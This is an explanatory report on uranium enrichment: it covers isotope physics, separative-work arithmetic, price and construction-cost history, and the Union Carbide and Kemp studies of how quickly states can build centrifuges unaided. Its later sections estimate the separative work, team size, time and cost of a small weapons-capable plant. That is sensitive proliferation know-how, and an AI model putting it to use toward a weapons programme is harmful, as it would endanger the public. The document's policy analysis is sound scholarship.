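# Uranium enrichment, its cost barrier, and the comparison with frontier AI training

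## What is uranium enrichment, and what is meant by its cost barrier?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235, above the 0.7 percent found in nature. The technology is dual-use because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive material of a nuclear weapon. Few states have built such plants. In 2022, four producers (Russia's Rosatom, the British-Dutch-German company Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano) held more than 99 percent of the world's commercial capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

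Many technologies spread because they became cheap. Uranium enrichment seems to be an exception, so it might be compared with frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, which also cost a great deal to train. The comparison depends on whether enrichment stayed costly, and "costly" can mean several things.

### Isotopes and enrichment levels

Isotopes are variants of an element with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, about 99.3 percent uranium-238 (146 neutrons) and 0.7 percent uranium-235 (143 neutrons). Chemical behaviour depends on the electrons, which match the protons in number, so the two isotopes react in essentially the same way and ordinary chemistry does not separate them. They differ in mass by 1.27 percent and respond differently to neutrons.

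A uranium-235 nucleus splits readily when a neutron strikes it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, a chain reaction sustains itself. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction alone because slow neutrons almost never split it and it absorbs too many of the fast ones without splitting. Natural uranium contains roughly 140 uranium-238 nuclei for each uranium-235 nucleus.

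Reactors and weapons need different shares of uranium-235 because they use neutrons of different speeds, as the physicist John Holdren explained in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026). Most power reactors contain ordinary water, which acts as a moderator, slowing the neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that a share of 3 to 5 percent is enough. The Canadian CANDU reactor uses heavy water instead and runs on natural, unenriched uranium. A weapon has no moderator and relies entirely on fast neutrons. Its designers prefer a share above 90 percent because the weapon then needs less uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, classifies uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched and uranium at or above 20 percent as highly enriched. An explosive is possible in theory at about 20 percent, though Holdren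 considers it hardly practical at that level.

Every enrichment process that has reached commercial scale exploits the difference in mass. Today's plants all use the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that holds a gaseous uranium compound. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. A cascade raises the share of uranium-235 in whatever gas it receives, and more stages or passes raise it further, so the process is not specific to fuel.

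### Separative work

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and sells it by the same unit. Two balances come first. With F for the mass of uranium feed, P for the enriched product and W for the leftover "tails", and x for the share of uranium-235 in each, a plant that loses nothing must satisfy

F = P + W

F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

and together these give the feed for each kilogram of product: F/P = (xP − xW)/(xF − xW).

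The work itself needs a way to say how thoroughly a quantity of uranium has separated into its isotopes. The physicist Paul Dirac derived one, the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises without limit as the material approaches purity in either isotope. Separative work is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered:

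ΔU = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

V has no units, so ΔU is in kilograms, and one SWU is one kilogram of separative work. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, stress that the SWU measures effort rather than energy. According to the World Nuclear Association, one SWU takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours in gaseous diffusion, the older method that pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, and around 50 in a modern centrifuge plant.

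Suppose one kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.5 percent uranium-235 is made from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.25 percent. This requires (4.5 − 0.25)/(0.711 − 0.25), or 9.22 kilograms of feed, of which 8.22 kilograms end up as tails.

| Stream | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.00 | 4.5% | 2.780 | 2.78 |
| Tails | 8.22 | 0.25% | 5.959 | 48.98 |
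| Feed | 9.22 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 44.89 |

Product plus tails minus feed is 2.78 + 48.98 − 44.89, or about 6.9 SWU.

Published figures for the same fuel differ because operators can choose how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Leaving less saves uranium but takes more separative work, so operators do it when uranium is expensive and enrichment is cheap. For fuel enriched to 5 percent, the World Nuclear Association gives 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of feed with tails at 0.25 percent, and 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kilograms with tails at 0.20 percent.

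### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to weapons material

Enriching uranium to 5 percent uranium-235 takes far more than a twentieth of the work needed to reach pure uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent the ratio is 19 to one, so the plant has already removed about 120 of the 140. There is also much less material left to process. A tonne of natural uranium yields only 120 or 130 kilograms at reactor grade, and further enrichment requires work on that smaller quantity alone.

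Counting atoms somewhat overstates the share of the work done by the time uranium reaches 5 percent enrichment. Using the SWU formula, Holdren calculates that for a final product at 93 percent, 71 percent of the total work comes before the 5 percent mark. He calculates that 97 percent of the work is done by 60 percent, the highest level Iran is known to have produced.

A large power reactor consumes about 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, and a weapon needs a tiny fraction of that. Wood and colleagues conclude that a centrifuge plant with just enough capacity to fuel one commercial reactor could make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Holdren gives a broadly similar estimate of 15 to 30 a year for the simplest and least efficient type of weapon, and about twice as many for a more efficient one.

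Holdren cites estimates that Iran's total enrichment capacity before June 2025 was 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. Its one power reactor would need around 150,000, so after decades of effort Iran could not have fuelled it from its own plants. Yet even the lower estimate would have been enough, in theory, for about six weapons a year. A programme can therefore be too small to fuel a power reactor but large enough to make a bomb, which complicates any general statement about what enrichment costs.

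### Unit cost, entry cost and political cost

Unit cost is the cost of one more unit of output from an established producer. The nearest public measure is the price that customers pay. American reactor operators paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, up from $97.66 the year before, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). At the 2025 price, enrichment costs about $750 for the kilogram of fuel in the example above and about $16 million for a large reactor's yearly supply. The World Nuclear Association puts enrichment at about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Wood and colleagues calculate that a country paying triple the market price to enrich at home would add less than 10 percent to the final cost of its nuclear power, which they call a small insurance premium for energy security.

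Entry cost is the money, time and skill a newcomer needs to reach a first useful result, including what is spent on failed attempts. For a commercial plant, it is billions of dollars. The French company Areva, Orano's forerunner, planned a $2 billion plant in Idaho but cancelled it. The American company USEC, now Centrus, estimated $3.5 billion for a plant in Ohio. Work there largely stopped in 2009 for lack of financing, and the demonstration machines that followed shut down in 2016. By comparison, American reactor operators' entire enrichment bill for 2025 was about $1.4 billion, for 13 million SWU.

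The U.S. government is now paying part of the cost of entering the industry. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced $2.7 billion over ten years for domestic enrichment, split equally among three companies. One is Orano, whose U.S. chief executive said in World Nuclear News's *US enrichment funding recipients flesh out plans* that there is "no mystery to making enriched uranium". Orano has decades of operating experience and finished a large centrifuge plant in France in 2011. It chose its Tennessee site in September 2024 and expects to begin production there in 2031.

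These sums are the cost of entering the commercial market. A state that wants a few weapons needs a much smaller plant, does not have to compete on price, and may accept machines that no commercial firm would run. Its difficulties are less about money than about the skill and time needed to learn to build the machines and keep thousands of them working together, so the billions spent in Ohio and Tennessee are poor evidence of how hard enrichment would be for such a state.

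Unit cost can fall while entry cost stays where it is, and for a commercial newcomer the fall can even make matters worse. USEC designed its Ohio plant for 3.8 million SWU a year. At the 2010 price of $160 per SWU, sales would have covered the estimated $3.5 billion in a little under six years, leaving aside running costs and interest. At the spot price of March 2016, $60, the same sales would have taken more than fifteen years. Established producers had already built their plants and kept them running, partly because centrifuges are expensive to stop and restart. Cheap enrichment was good for their customers and gave a newcomer less reason to build. (The price fall does not explain why the Ohio project stalled, since that happened before it.)

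Political cost, which does not appear in a plant's accounts, is what a state risks by trying: detection, sanctions, the loss of allies, or attack. Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war in June 2025, and European powers reimposed United Nations sanctions after Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*, 2025). The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, and that September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

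Scholars disagree about how far such losses outweigh the gains. Nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly without having done so, could in theory deter an opponent who fears pushing the state to build one, but it could also provoke a preventive attack. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) examines Iran's experience with both possibilities. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark compared latent states across a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected it to harm Iran more than it helped. Later events fit that forecast, but one country's experience is not enough to establish a statistical pattern across latent states.

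The burden also varies greatly between states. Japan and Brazil run small enrichment plants without being bombed. Pakistan and Iran even won broad public support at home by turning their centrifuge programmes into symbols of national power, according to Wood and colleagues. And most of the burden falls on a state only after others discover its programme. A centrifuge plant is much harder to detect than a diffusion plant, and Iran's programme had run in secret for more than fifteen years before outsiders exposed it in 2002.

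Entry cost and political cost are harder to separate in a real programme than in theory. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 and reported its first tiny amounts of low-enriched uranium in 2006. Technical difficulty accounts for some of those nineteen years, and so does diplomacy, since Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003 and resumed it only in January 2006.

### The claim under test

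The claim is that enrichment spread slowly because it stayed expensive, and that where it did spread, it spread through illicit transfer (theft, smuggling or covert sale). By contrast, the price of technologies such as DNA sequencing collapsed. The cost of reading a human genome fell 190,000-fold in two decades, to about $500 by 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*.

"Expensive" could refer to any of the three costs, and each reading needs different evidence. If it means unit cost, the price of a SWU should have stayed high over the decades. If it means entry cost, newcomers should have failed often or taken a very long time, whatever happened to the price. If states that could afford a plant declined to build one for fear of sanctions or attack, enrichment still spread slowly, but a cost barrier in the ordinary sense was not what stopped them. The barrier also depends on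 who is entering, since a price low enough to discourage a commercial rival matters little to a government that wants weapons. Enrichers sell reactor fuel under international supervision and do not offer bomb material at the same rate.

The remark about illicit transfer is a claim about what would have happened without it. Wood and colleagues trace the centrifuge from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea, largely through the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan and his black-market network. This history doesn't show that the recipients would have failed without the transfers. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) disputes the common view that technology still plays a central part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. From the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, Kemp argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge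 of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. If he is right, the stolen designs mainly saved the recipients time, and the slow spread of enrichment needs an explanation other than technical difficulty. If most states could not have managed alone, the recipients' reliance on stolen designs is evidence of how high the cost barrier was.

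## How much cheaper has enrichment become?

The electricity needed for one SWU has fallen about fiftyfold since the 1940s, almost entirely because gas centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion. The price of a SWU fell by nearly four-fifths between 2009 and 2018, then rose more than sixfold to a record in August 2026. Neither figure measures the unit cost of production, because electricity is only one of a producer's expenses and the price also depends on world enrichment capacity and on who is willing to buy from Russia.

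### The wartime methods

By the early 1940s physicists knew several ways to separate isotopes. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, tried the centrifuge alongside gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Electromagnetic separation uses a magnetic field, which bends the paths of light uranium ions more sharply than those of heavy ones. The centrifuge was ahead in early laboratory work. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, used one to separate chlorine isotopes in 1934, and he and his colleagues separated uranium isotopes in 1941.

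The wartime machines were heavy and slow. Waters (2003), in *The American Gas Centrifuge*, reports that one ran for 93 days, while a longer one failed during tests for reasons that remained unclear. The longer machine had a capacity of 1 SWU a year, so it would have needed almost seven years to produce a kilogram of ordinary reactor fuel.

The project stopped its centrifuge work in January 1944 and continued with the other two methods. Engineers did not yet have bearings that could run reliably at centrifuge speeds. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the government concentrated on diffusion because the need was urgent and diffusion was the more developed technology. The first diffusion plant, K-25 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, began shipping enriched uranium in March 1945, and by 1956 the United States had built two more, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth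 in Ohio. Paducah, the last of the three to operate, closed in 2013, so a choice the government made for speed rather than low running costs affected American enrichment costs for almost seventy years.

### Why the centrifuge uses so much less electricity

Physicists measure how well a single stage works by its separation factor, α. This is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the richer stream leaving the stage, divided by the same ratio in the poorer stream:

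α = [xP/(1 − xP)] / [xW/(1 − xW)]

A stage that did nothing would have a factor of exactly 1.

Both methods use uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently warmed. In gaseous diffusion, the lighter molecules move slightly faster and so pass through a porous barrier slightly more often. At a given temperature, a molecule's average speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its mass. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 atomic mass units with uranium-235 in it and 352 with uranium-238, so the best possible factor is

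α = √(352/349) ≈ 1.004

No improvement to the barrier can raise this limit, because it follows from the ratio of the two masses.

The centrifuge depends on the difference between the masses instead. For gas that spins with the cylinder and is otherwise at rest, the factor between axis and wall is

α = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v²/2RT]

where M₂ and M₁ are the molar masses, v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. The difference of three mass units counts in full, however heavy the molecule, and the effect grows rapidly with speed. A gentle circulation of gas along the cylinder increases the separation further. Working centrifuges typically achieve factors of 1.2 to 1.5.

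The gap between 1.004 and 1.2 looks modest until the stages multiply. In an ideal cascade, each stage takes in gas with some isotope ratio and sends forward a stream with √α times that ratio, while the stream it sends back has 1/√α times the ratio. To span the range from tails at 0.25 percent uranium-235 to fuel at 4.5 percent, the cascade must raise the isotope ratio by a factor of 18.8. The number of stages is therefore

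N = ln 18.8 / (½ ln α)

This gives about 1,470 stages when α is 1.004, 32 when α is 1.2, and about 15 when α is 1.5. These idealised results agree well with the trade magazine's figures for commercial plants, which are more than 1,000 stages for diffusion and about a hundred times fewer for centrifuges.

Every diffusion stage also uses a lot of power. The gas loses pressure as it crosses the barrier, so a compressor has to restore it before the next stage, and a diffusion plant has hundreds or thousands of large compressors. A centrifuge spins in a vacuum, so little friction slows it. A diffusion plant draws about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, while a typical centrifuge plant draws about 160, comparable to a building used for food service.

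At an assumed electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, diffusion uses $125 of electricity per SWU (2,500 kilowatt-hours), and a modern centrifuge plant uses about $2.50 (roughly 50 kilowatt-hours). A centrifuge plant saves much less on equipment. Each precision machine handles very little gas, so a commercial plant needs a great many cascades running in parallel.

Centrifuges also made smaller plants practical. A diffusion plant cannot produce reactor fuel until its thousand or more stages are working together, but one centrifuge cascade can produce a little by itself. Commercial operators can therefore add capacity one cascade at a time, and a state can build a small first plant.

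### How the centrifuge became commercial

The design that succeeded came from the Soviet Union, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, began working on centrifuges in 1946. His machine was much smaller and simpler than the American wartime ones. After his release in 1956, American intelligence agents intercepted him, and he eventually agreed to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, where he stayed from 1958 to 1960. Waters's figures for the machine's output and power draw work out to less than 200 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Before anyone had tried to commercialize it, Zippe's centrifuge already needed less than a tenth of the electricity of diffusion, not counting what the rest of a plant would have used.

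The United States then classified the technology. Zippe returned to Europe and continued his work, and Nuclear Engineering International traces the basic Russian, American and European designs to him. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany pursued the centrifuge together through Urenco, established in 1970. According to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026), the British government and the Netherlands still own a third of Urenco each, and two German utilities share the other third. Urenco's designs later reached Pakistan through theft, but the company mattered commercially because it sold centrifuge enrichment to power companies while the United States still relied on diffusion.

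The Americans had kept up technically. From 1960 the companies Union Carbide and Garrett developed Zippe's machine for the government. According to Waters, they raised the output of a single centrifuge a hundredfold in less than ten years. In 1977 President Carter chose the Ohio site for a large centrifuge plant. The government abandoned the project in 1985, after building two of the six planned process buildings and installing only a first batch of machines. It had spent more than $3 billion on centrifuge development over about twenty years.

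Waters gives three reasons for the cancellation: demand for enriched uranium was falling, the world had too much capacity, and a new laser method promised cheaper separation. He was chief scientist at USEC, which was trying to revive the American design when he wrote, so he had reason to stress that the machines had worked, but the magazine's history of the programme is similar. Each American machine in the government's programme produced about 200 SWU a year, while the Urenco model that supplied more than half of that company's capacity in 2003 produced about 40. Higher output per machine was not enough for commercial success, because a producer also needs to make thousands of machines cheaply, keep them running and find customers. Urenco had done all of this while the American programme stopped and started.

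Two large diffusion plants were still running in 2008 despite their power bills, one in the United States and one in France. Their owners had paid for the buildings and equipment decades earlier, so they could compete as long as the price of a SWU covered electricity and other running costs. The 2009 price of $163 was high enough for a plant with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. By August 2018 the price had fallen to $34, which would have covered the power bill alone only if electricity cost less than 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

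### What customers paid

Enrichment prices from the diffusion era are a poor guide to cost, because the United States enriched uranium in plants it had first built for weapons, and the government ran the service until the 1990s. Prices from the past two decades come from a commercial market with several kinds of contract. UxC's *Nuclear Fuel Price Indicators* separates spot offers, for delivery within twelve months, from long-term offers, for deliveries over several years. Both differ from the average price that reactor operators pay in a given year, which includes purchases under older contracts.

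| Decade | Date | Dollars per SWU | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | April 2009 | 163 | Spot, highest of the decade |
| 2010s | March 2016 | 60 | Spot |
| 2010s | August 2018 | 34 | Spot, lowest of the decade |
| 2020s | 2024 | 97.66 | Average paid by American reactor operators |
| 2020s | 2025 | 108.70 | Average paid by American reactor operators |
| 2020s | December 2025 | 200 | Spot |
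| 2020s | August 2026 | 181 | Long-term |
| 2020s | August 2026 | 215 | Spot, latest |

These prices are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about half between 2009 and 2025, so the April 2009 peak would be roughly $245 in 2025 dollars. The August 2026 price of $215 is therefore a record only before adjusting for inflation. The $215 figure comes from Freedom Bunker's *NRC Approves Security Plan For NANO's Laser Enrichment Partner* (2026), a blog post that relays a market report by the investment bank Jefferies.

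The price fell to $34 mainly because Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, which left enrichers with more capacity than customers. Better technology had little to do with it. The price has risen since 2022 because buyers began to look for alternatives to Russian supply after the invasion of Ukraine, while interest in nuclear power was growing, and not because a SWU requires more work. The world has more enrichment capacity than it needs if Russian plants are included, but too little without them. The spot and long-term prices from December 2025 onwards therefore include a large scarcity premium.

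The United States has banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, but waivers last until January 2028, and Russia still supplied 26 percent of the SWU that American reactor operators bought in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Those operators paid, on average, about half of the spot price at the end of that year. They probably bought much of their enrichment under contracts signed when it was cheaper, and if so, their average price will keep rising as those contracts expire. Freedom Bunker reports a Jefferies estimate that, at spot prices in August 2026, enrichment made up $1,340 of the $4,366 cost of a kilogram of enriched uranium, or 31 percent.

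### What a new plant costs

Since electricity is now a minor expense, the cost of a SWU from a new plant depends mainly on the cost of building the plant. USEC published estimates for its project in Ohio, which revived the government's centrifuge design. In 2003 it expected a commercial plant to cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion and hoped to build it by the end of the decade. It later raised the estimate to $3.5 billion for 3.8 million SWU a year, or about $920 per SWU of annual capacity.

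To recover a capital cost K over n years at an interest rate r, a plant has to earn each year

K·r / [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

If K is $920 and the plant runs at full production for thirty years, the capital charge is about $60 per SWU at 5 percent interest and about $98 at 10 percent. Electricity adds $2.50, for a total of roughly $62 to $100 before wages and maintenance. The old diffusion plants, whose construction costs had long since been paid, would have needed $125 of electricity per SWU at the same power price. A new centrifuge plant of this kind would therefore have been about a fifth to a half cheaper than an old diffusion plant, a much smaller saving than the fiftyfold reduction in electricity suggests.

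The calculation also explains much of what happened in Ohio. USEC asked the government to guarantee a $2 billion loan but did not get the guarantee. In November 2013, with spot prices at their lowest in more than a decade, the company said it did not believe the plant was economically viable without further government support, according to the WISE Uranium Project's news collection *Centrus Portsmouth "American Centrifuge Plant" project, USA*. USEC went into bankruptcy soon afterwards and emerged as Centrus.

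At 2026 prices the same plant would look attractive. Even if construction costs have risen by half along with consumer prices, the capital charge would be about $90 to $145 per SWU, below the long-term price of $181. Centrus began making centrifuges for commercial use again in December 2025 and expects the first new ones to start operating in Ohio in 2029. It plans to spend more than $560 million on its centrifuge factory, not including the enrichment plant itself. Freedom Bunker reports that Bank of America lowered its target for the company's share price in October 2026, citing the "rising complexity" of the expansion. The price of enrichment could also fall again if Russian supply returned to Western markets. That risk may be one reason companies still want public money when prices seem high enough to justify building without it.

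A producer that already has a working site can expand faster. Urenco's American subsidiary is adding 700,000 SWU of yearly capacity to its New Mexico plant between 2025 and 2027 by installing eight more cascades in an existing building. Six of them were producing by October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026). Expansion takes longer when it requires a new building, even at an existing site. The Vanguard USA's *Urenco USA produces first commercial LEU+ in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the company will start building another plant on the site in 2029, with a capacity of 2.1 million SWU a year. Its first cascades should begin production in 2032, and installation will continue until 2036. The existing plant opened in 2010, can produce 4.3 million SWU a year and meets about a third of American demand.

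### The average yearly fall

Electricity is the only part of the cost with comparable figures from both eras. A fiftyfold reduction between 1945 and 2026 averages about 5 percent a year, but most of it came when producers replaced one method with another, and a change of that size cannot happen again. At around 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for just over 1 percent of the August 2026 spot price, so eliminating its use would hardly lower the total.

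The rate of decline is lower when measured by price. Between April 2009 and August 2026, the spot price rose by about 1.6 percent a year in current dollars, which is a fall of less than 1 percent a year after inflation. This result is sensitive to the dates chosen, because the price fell by about 15 percent a year from 2009 to 2018 and then rose by about 26 percent a year over the following eight years. By comparison, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by roughly 45 percent a year for two decades.

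Established producers came to spend very little on the electricity to run a plant, and they could add cascades fairly quickly where a suitable building already stood. The machines and buildings did not become cheap in the same way, and a producer has to pay for them years before it sells the output. So the claim that enrichment stayed costly is largely right about construction, though wrong about electricity. The low prices of the 2010s are weak evidence against that claim, because they were too low to cover the cost of a new plant.

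## Can a state build centrifuges without outside help?

By one count, fourteen countries have developed a centrifuge good enough for weapons material without foreign help, in about two years on average. Building a plant full of working cascades takes longer, and no country is known to have made its first bomb with centrifuges it developed entirely by itself. Starting a weapons programme therefore costs far less than the billions needed for a commercial plant, but it remains uncertain how many states could make a bomb this way without help.

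### The Union Carbide studies

In 1960 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of the country's nuclear weapons and nuclear power, asked Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge enrichment plant, which other countries could make a bomb with centrifuges. The company's answer, *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Batch and Von Halle, 1960), came eleven days after the commission's first letter. In its covering letter, the company warned that it had no special qualifications for translating American requirements into foreign ones and had not had time for a thorough investigation.

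The study started from an American estimate of three years to build a small plant and one more year to produce the first weapon. The plant would make enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon a year. To convert this estimate for other countries, the authors compared each country's use of steel and electricity with that of the United States. One index, S, used national totals, and another, L, used consumption per person. They combined the two:

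relative industrial capability = √(S × L)

They then checked this measure against the time, cost and labour that industrial projects had taken in countries with usable records. By their estimates, construction would take 1.3 times as long as in the United States in an industrial country, 1.8 times as long in an intermediate one and 2.4 times as long in a non-industrial one. Adding the final year gives about 5, 6.5 and 8 years respectively to a first weapon.

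This method treats a centrifuge plant like any other factory, so it does not account for skills specific to centrifuges. The paper avoids part of that difficulty by assuming that a country would buy a prototype and copy it. The country would still have to connect many machines into a cascade, and the paper reports no sign that anyone had by then run even two centrifuges together.

Union Carbide revised the estimates four years later in *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964). The title refers to the "Nth country problem", the worry that an unknown number of additional states would get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, released both studies and a White House summary of the new figures.

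| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, knowing American results | 1964, without that knowledge | Outside help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 5 years | 8 years | None |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | 7 years | 9 years | Some imported equipment |
| Non-industrial | Egypt, Cuba | 8 years | 9 years | Not possible | Advisers and most of the equipment |

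The 1960 estimate for an industrial country was five years, assuming it had a prototype to copy. The 1964 estimate was also five years if the country knew the American results, but eight if it did not. The main new finding in 1964 was how much time that knowledge would save, about three years for an industrial country and about two for an intermediate one. A non-industrial country could not develop centrifuges on its own.

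In their 1964 study, Levin and colleagues also expected countries to avoid the centrifuge if they had neither their own centrifuge programme nor access to someone else's results. A reactor that made plutonium, the other bomb material, was less likely to fail because the open literature described how to build one. They considered money a smaller obstacle, except in the poorest countries. They estimated that one version of the plant would cost about $43.5 million in such a country, and thought better machines might cut that by as much as three-quarters.

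Between the two studies, Union Carbide engineers built centrifuges, starting from Zippe's design, because the commission wanted to learn how easily other countries could do the same. The team never had more than fifteen people. Within fifteen months it had learned to make every component and had run a cascade at 80 percent efficiency, according to a history by Scott Kemp that the National Security Archive cites.

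The 1960 study had allowed three years just for developing an improved version of Zippe's machine, so it probably overestimated the time needed for this step. But the small team had a proven design and an employer that had been enriching uranium for more than a decade, advantages a newcomer would lack. The 1964 estimates, which drew on the team's work, still gave an informed industrial country five years, because running a first cascade quickly did not shorten the rest of the job.

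### Kemp's twenty programmes

In his 2014 article, Kemp went much further than Union Carbide, claiming that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge. Kemp, who had advised the State Department on nonproliferation before joining MIT, laid out much of the evidence in a chapter of Sokolski's edited volume *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). He criticises analysts in that chapter for reasoning from the latest scandals, which mostly involve smuggling, and proposes studying the technology's whole history instead.

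Kemp studied the twenty countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges. Seventeen started with small, simple machines, and fourteen developed those machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons material. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, puts the number of programmes he studied at 21 and adds that he interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts thirteen unaided successes in his summary of the article, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. These discrepancies do not affect the argument.

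The unaided programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. Most of this work took place in the 1960s and 1970s, and the teams typically had ten to twenty engineers. Kemp singles out the American and British programmes, which each took about fifteen months. Their engineers began in 1960 with almost no relevant knowledge and only modest educations. Mass-producing the machines was easier than designing them. The British programme hired unskilled workers, whom Kemp describes as "milkmen", for its first pilot plant, and he estimates that 15 to 30 people on an assembly line could equip a small weapons plant in a year.

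Australia had the slowest independent programme on record. It took almost six years, with a team that started at three people and never exceeded six. That is at most about 36 person-years of work, compared with at most 19 for the American team, so much of the difference in speed came from team size.

Kemp's six years for Australia end with a working cascade, while his average ends with a machine ready for production. If the "11" is a standard deviation, six years is about four standard deviations above the mean. No value in a group of n cases can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is about 3.5 for fourteen cases. In that case, the average must either leave Australia out or count its time only to an earlier stage, and the time to a working cascade across all the programmes could be well over two years.

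Whether a programme was "unaided" depends on what counts as help. The U.S. government released Zippe's reports to the public between 1958 and 1960, and Kemp says that almost all the new programmes of the next two decades started from them. These programmes count as independent because no foreign government or supplier helped with the work. By that standard Britain is a doubtful case, since Kemp says that the United States deliberately gave it the technology in 1960. Kemp also says that Israeli students learned centrifuge physics from American experts in the 1970s and 1980s. The fourteen cases show that countries could build a centrifuge once someone else had published a working design.

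A larger gap is that a list of countries that succeeded cannot give the rate of failure. The Manhattan Project's attempt failed, although in 1941 the centrifuge had received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts Kemp's explanation that every engineering solution the Americans needed already existed, most of them from around 1900, but Beams's group did not find the right combination. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, called this "a pretty bold conclusion". If Kemp is right, advanced manufacturing was not the obstacle, but the episode also shows that a capable and well-funded team can fail when it doesn't know which design will work. Zippe's reports removed most of that uncertainty for later teams.

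The successes also do not cover the full range of countries. The independent programmes that Kemp lists after 1960 were in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil. Some of these countries were poor, but all had universities and an industrial base, and Union Carbide had ranked none of them as non-industrial. Extending these cases to "nearly all states" depends on a further argument, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), that the technology has "remained static" while the abilities of states have grown for half a century. This is plausible, since a team today has computers, better machine tools and far more published research than the Australians had in 1965. But the historical record better supports the more modest claim Oelrich and Barzashka make in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, that "even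 moderately technically advanced nations" can build and operate centrifuges.

### What a small plant would cost

Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year "might be had for as little as $20 million" in 2014. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it.

The chapter shows where a figure of this size could come from. In 1959 the German company Degussa offered a basic centrifuge for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 money. Kemp multiplies this price by the number of machines in a small plant and gets less than $10 million. He adds that buildings, piping and control systems might account for most of the final cost, which is consistent with a total of around $20 million. The calculation assumes that Degussa's price covered the cost of making the machines.

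Union Carbide estimated in 1960 that an enrichment plant using the improved machine would cost about $6 million in the United States, with the installed centrifuges making up 37 percent of that. Consumer prices rose nearly eightfold between 1960 and 2012, so the total is about $46 million in 2012 money. The plant would have had roughly twice the output of Kemp's, so the two estimates are reasonably close. For a non-industrial country, Union Carbide put the cost at $9.9 million, or about $77 million in 2012 money. With the cruder machine available in 1960, that cost would have been $60 million, or more than $450 million in 2012 money.

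Scaling down the commercial plant planned in Ohio gives a similar estimate. At that plant's estimated $920 per SWU of yearly capacity, enough capacity for one simple weapon a year (around 10,000 SWU) would cost about $9 million. A small plant would cost more per SWU because it would lack economies of scale, but most of the gap between $20 million and $3.5 billion comes from the difference in size.

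None of these sums is the full cost of entry, because they leave out the years of development, the failed attempts and the work of turning enriched uranium into a weapon. A state that already had a proven design and a competent team might build a plant for roughly Kemp's price. His critics focus mostly on what it would cost to get that design and team.

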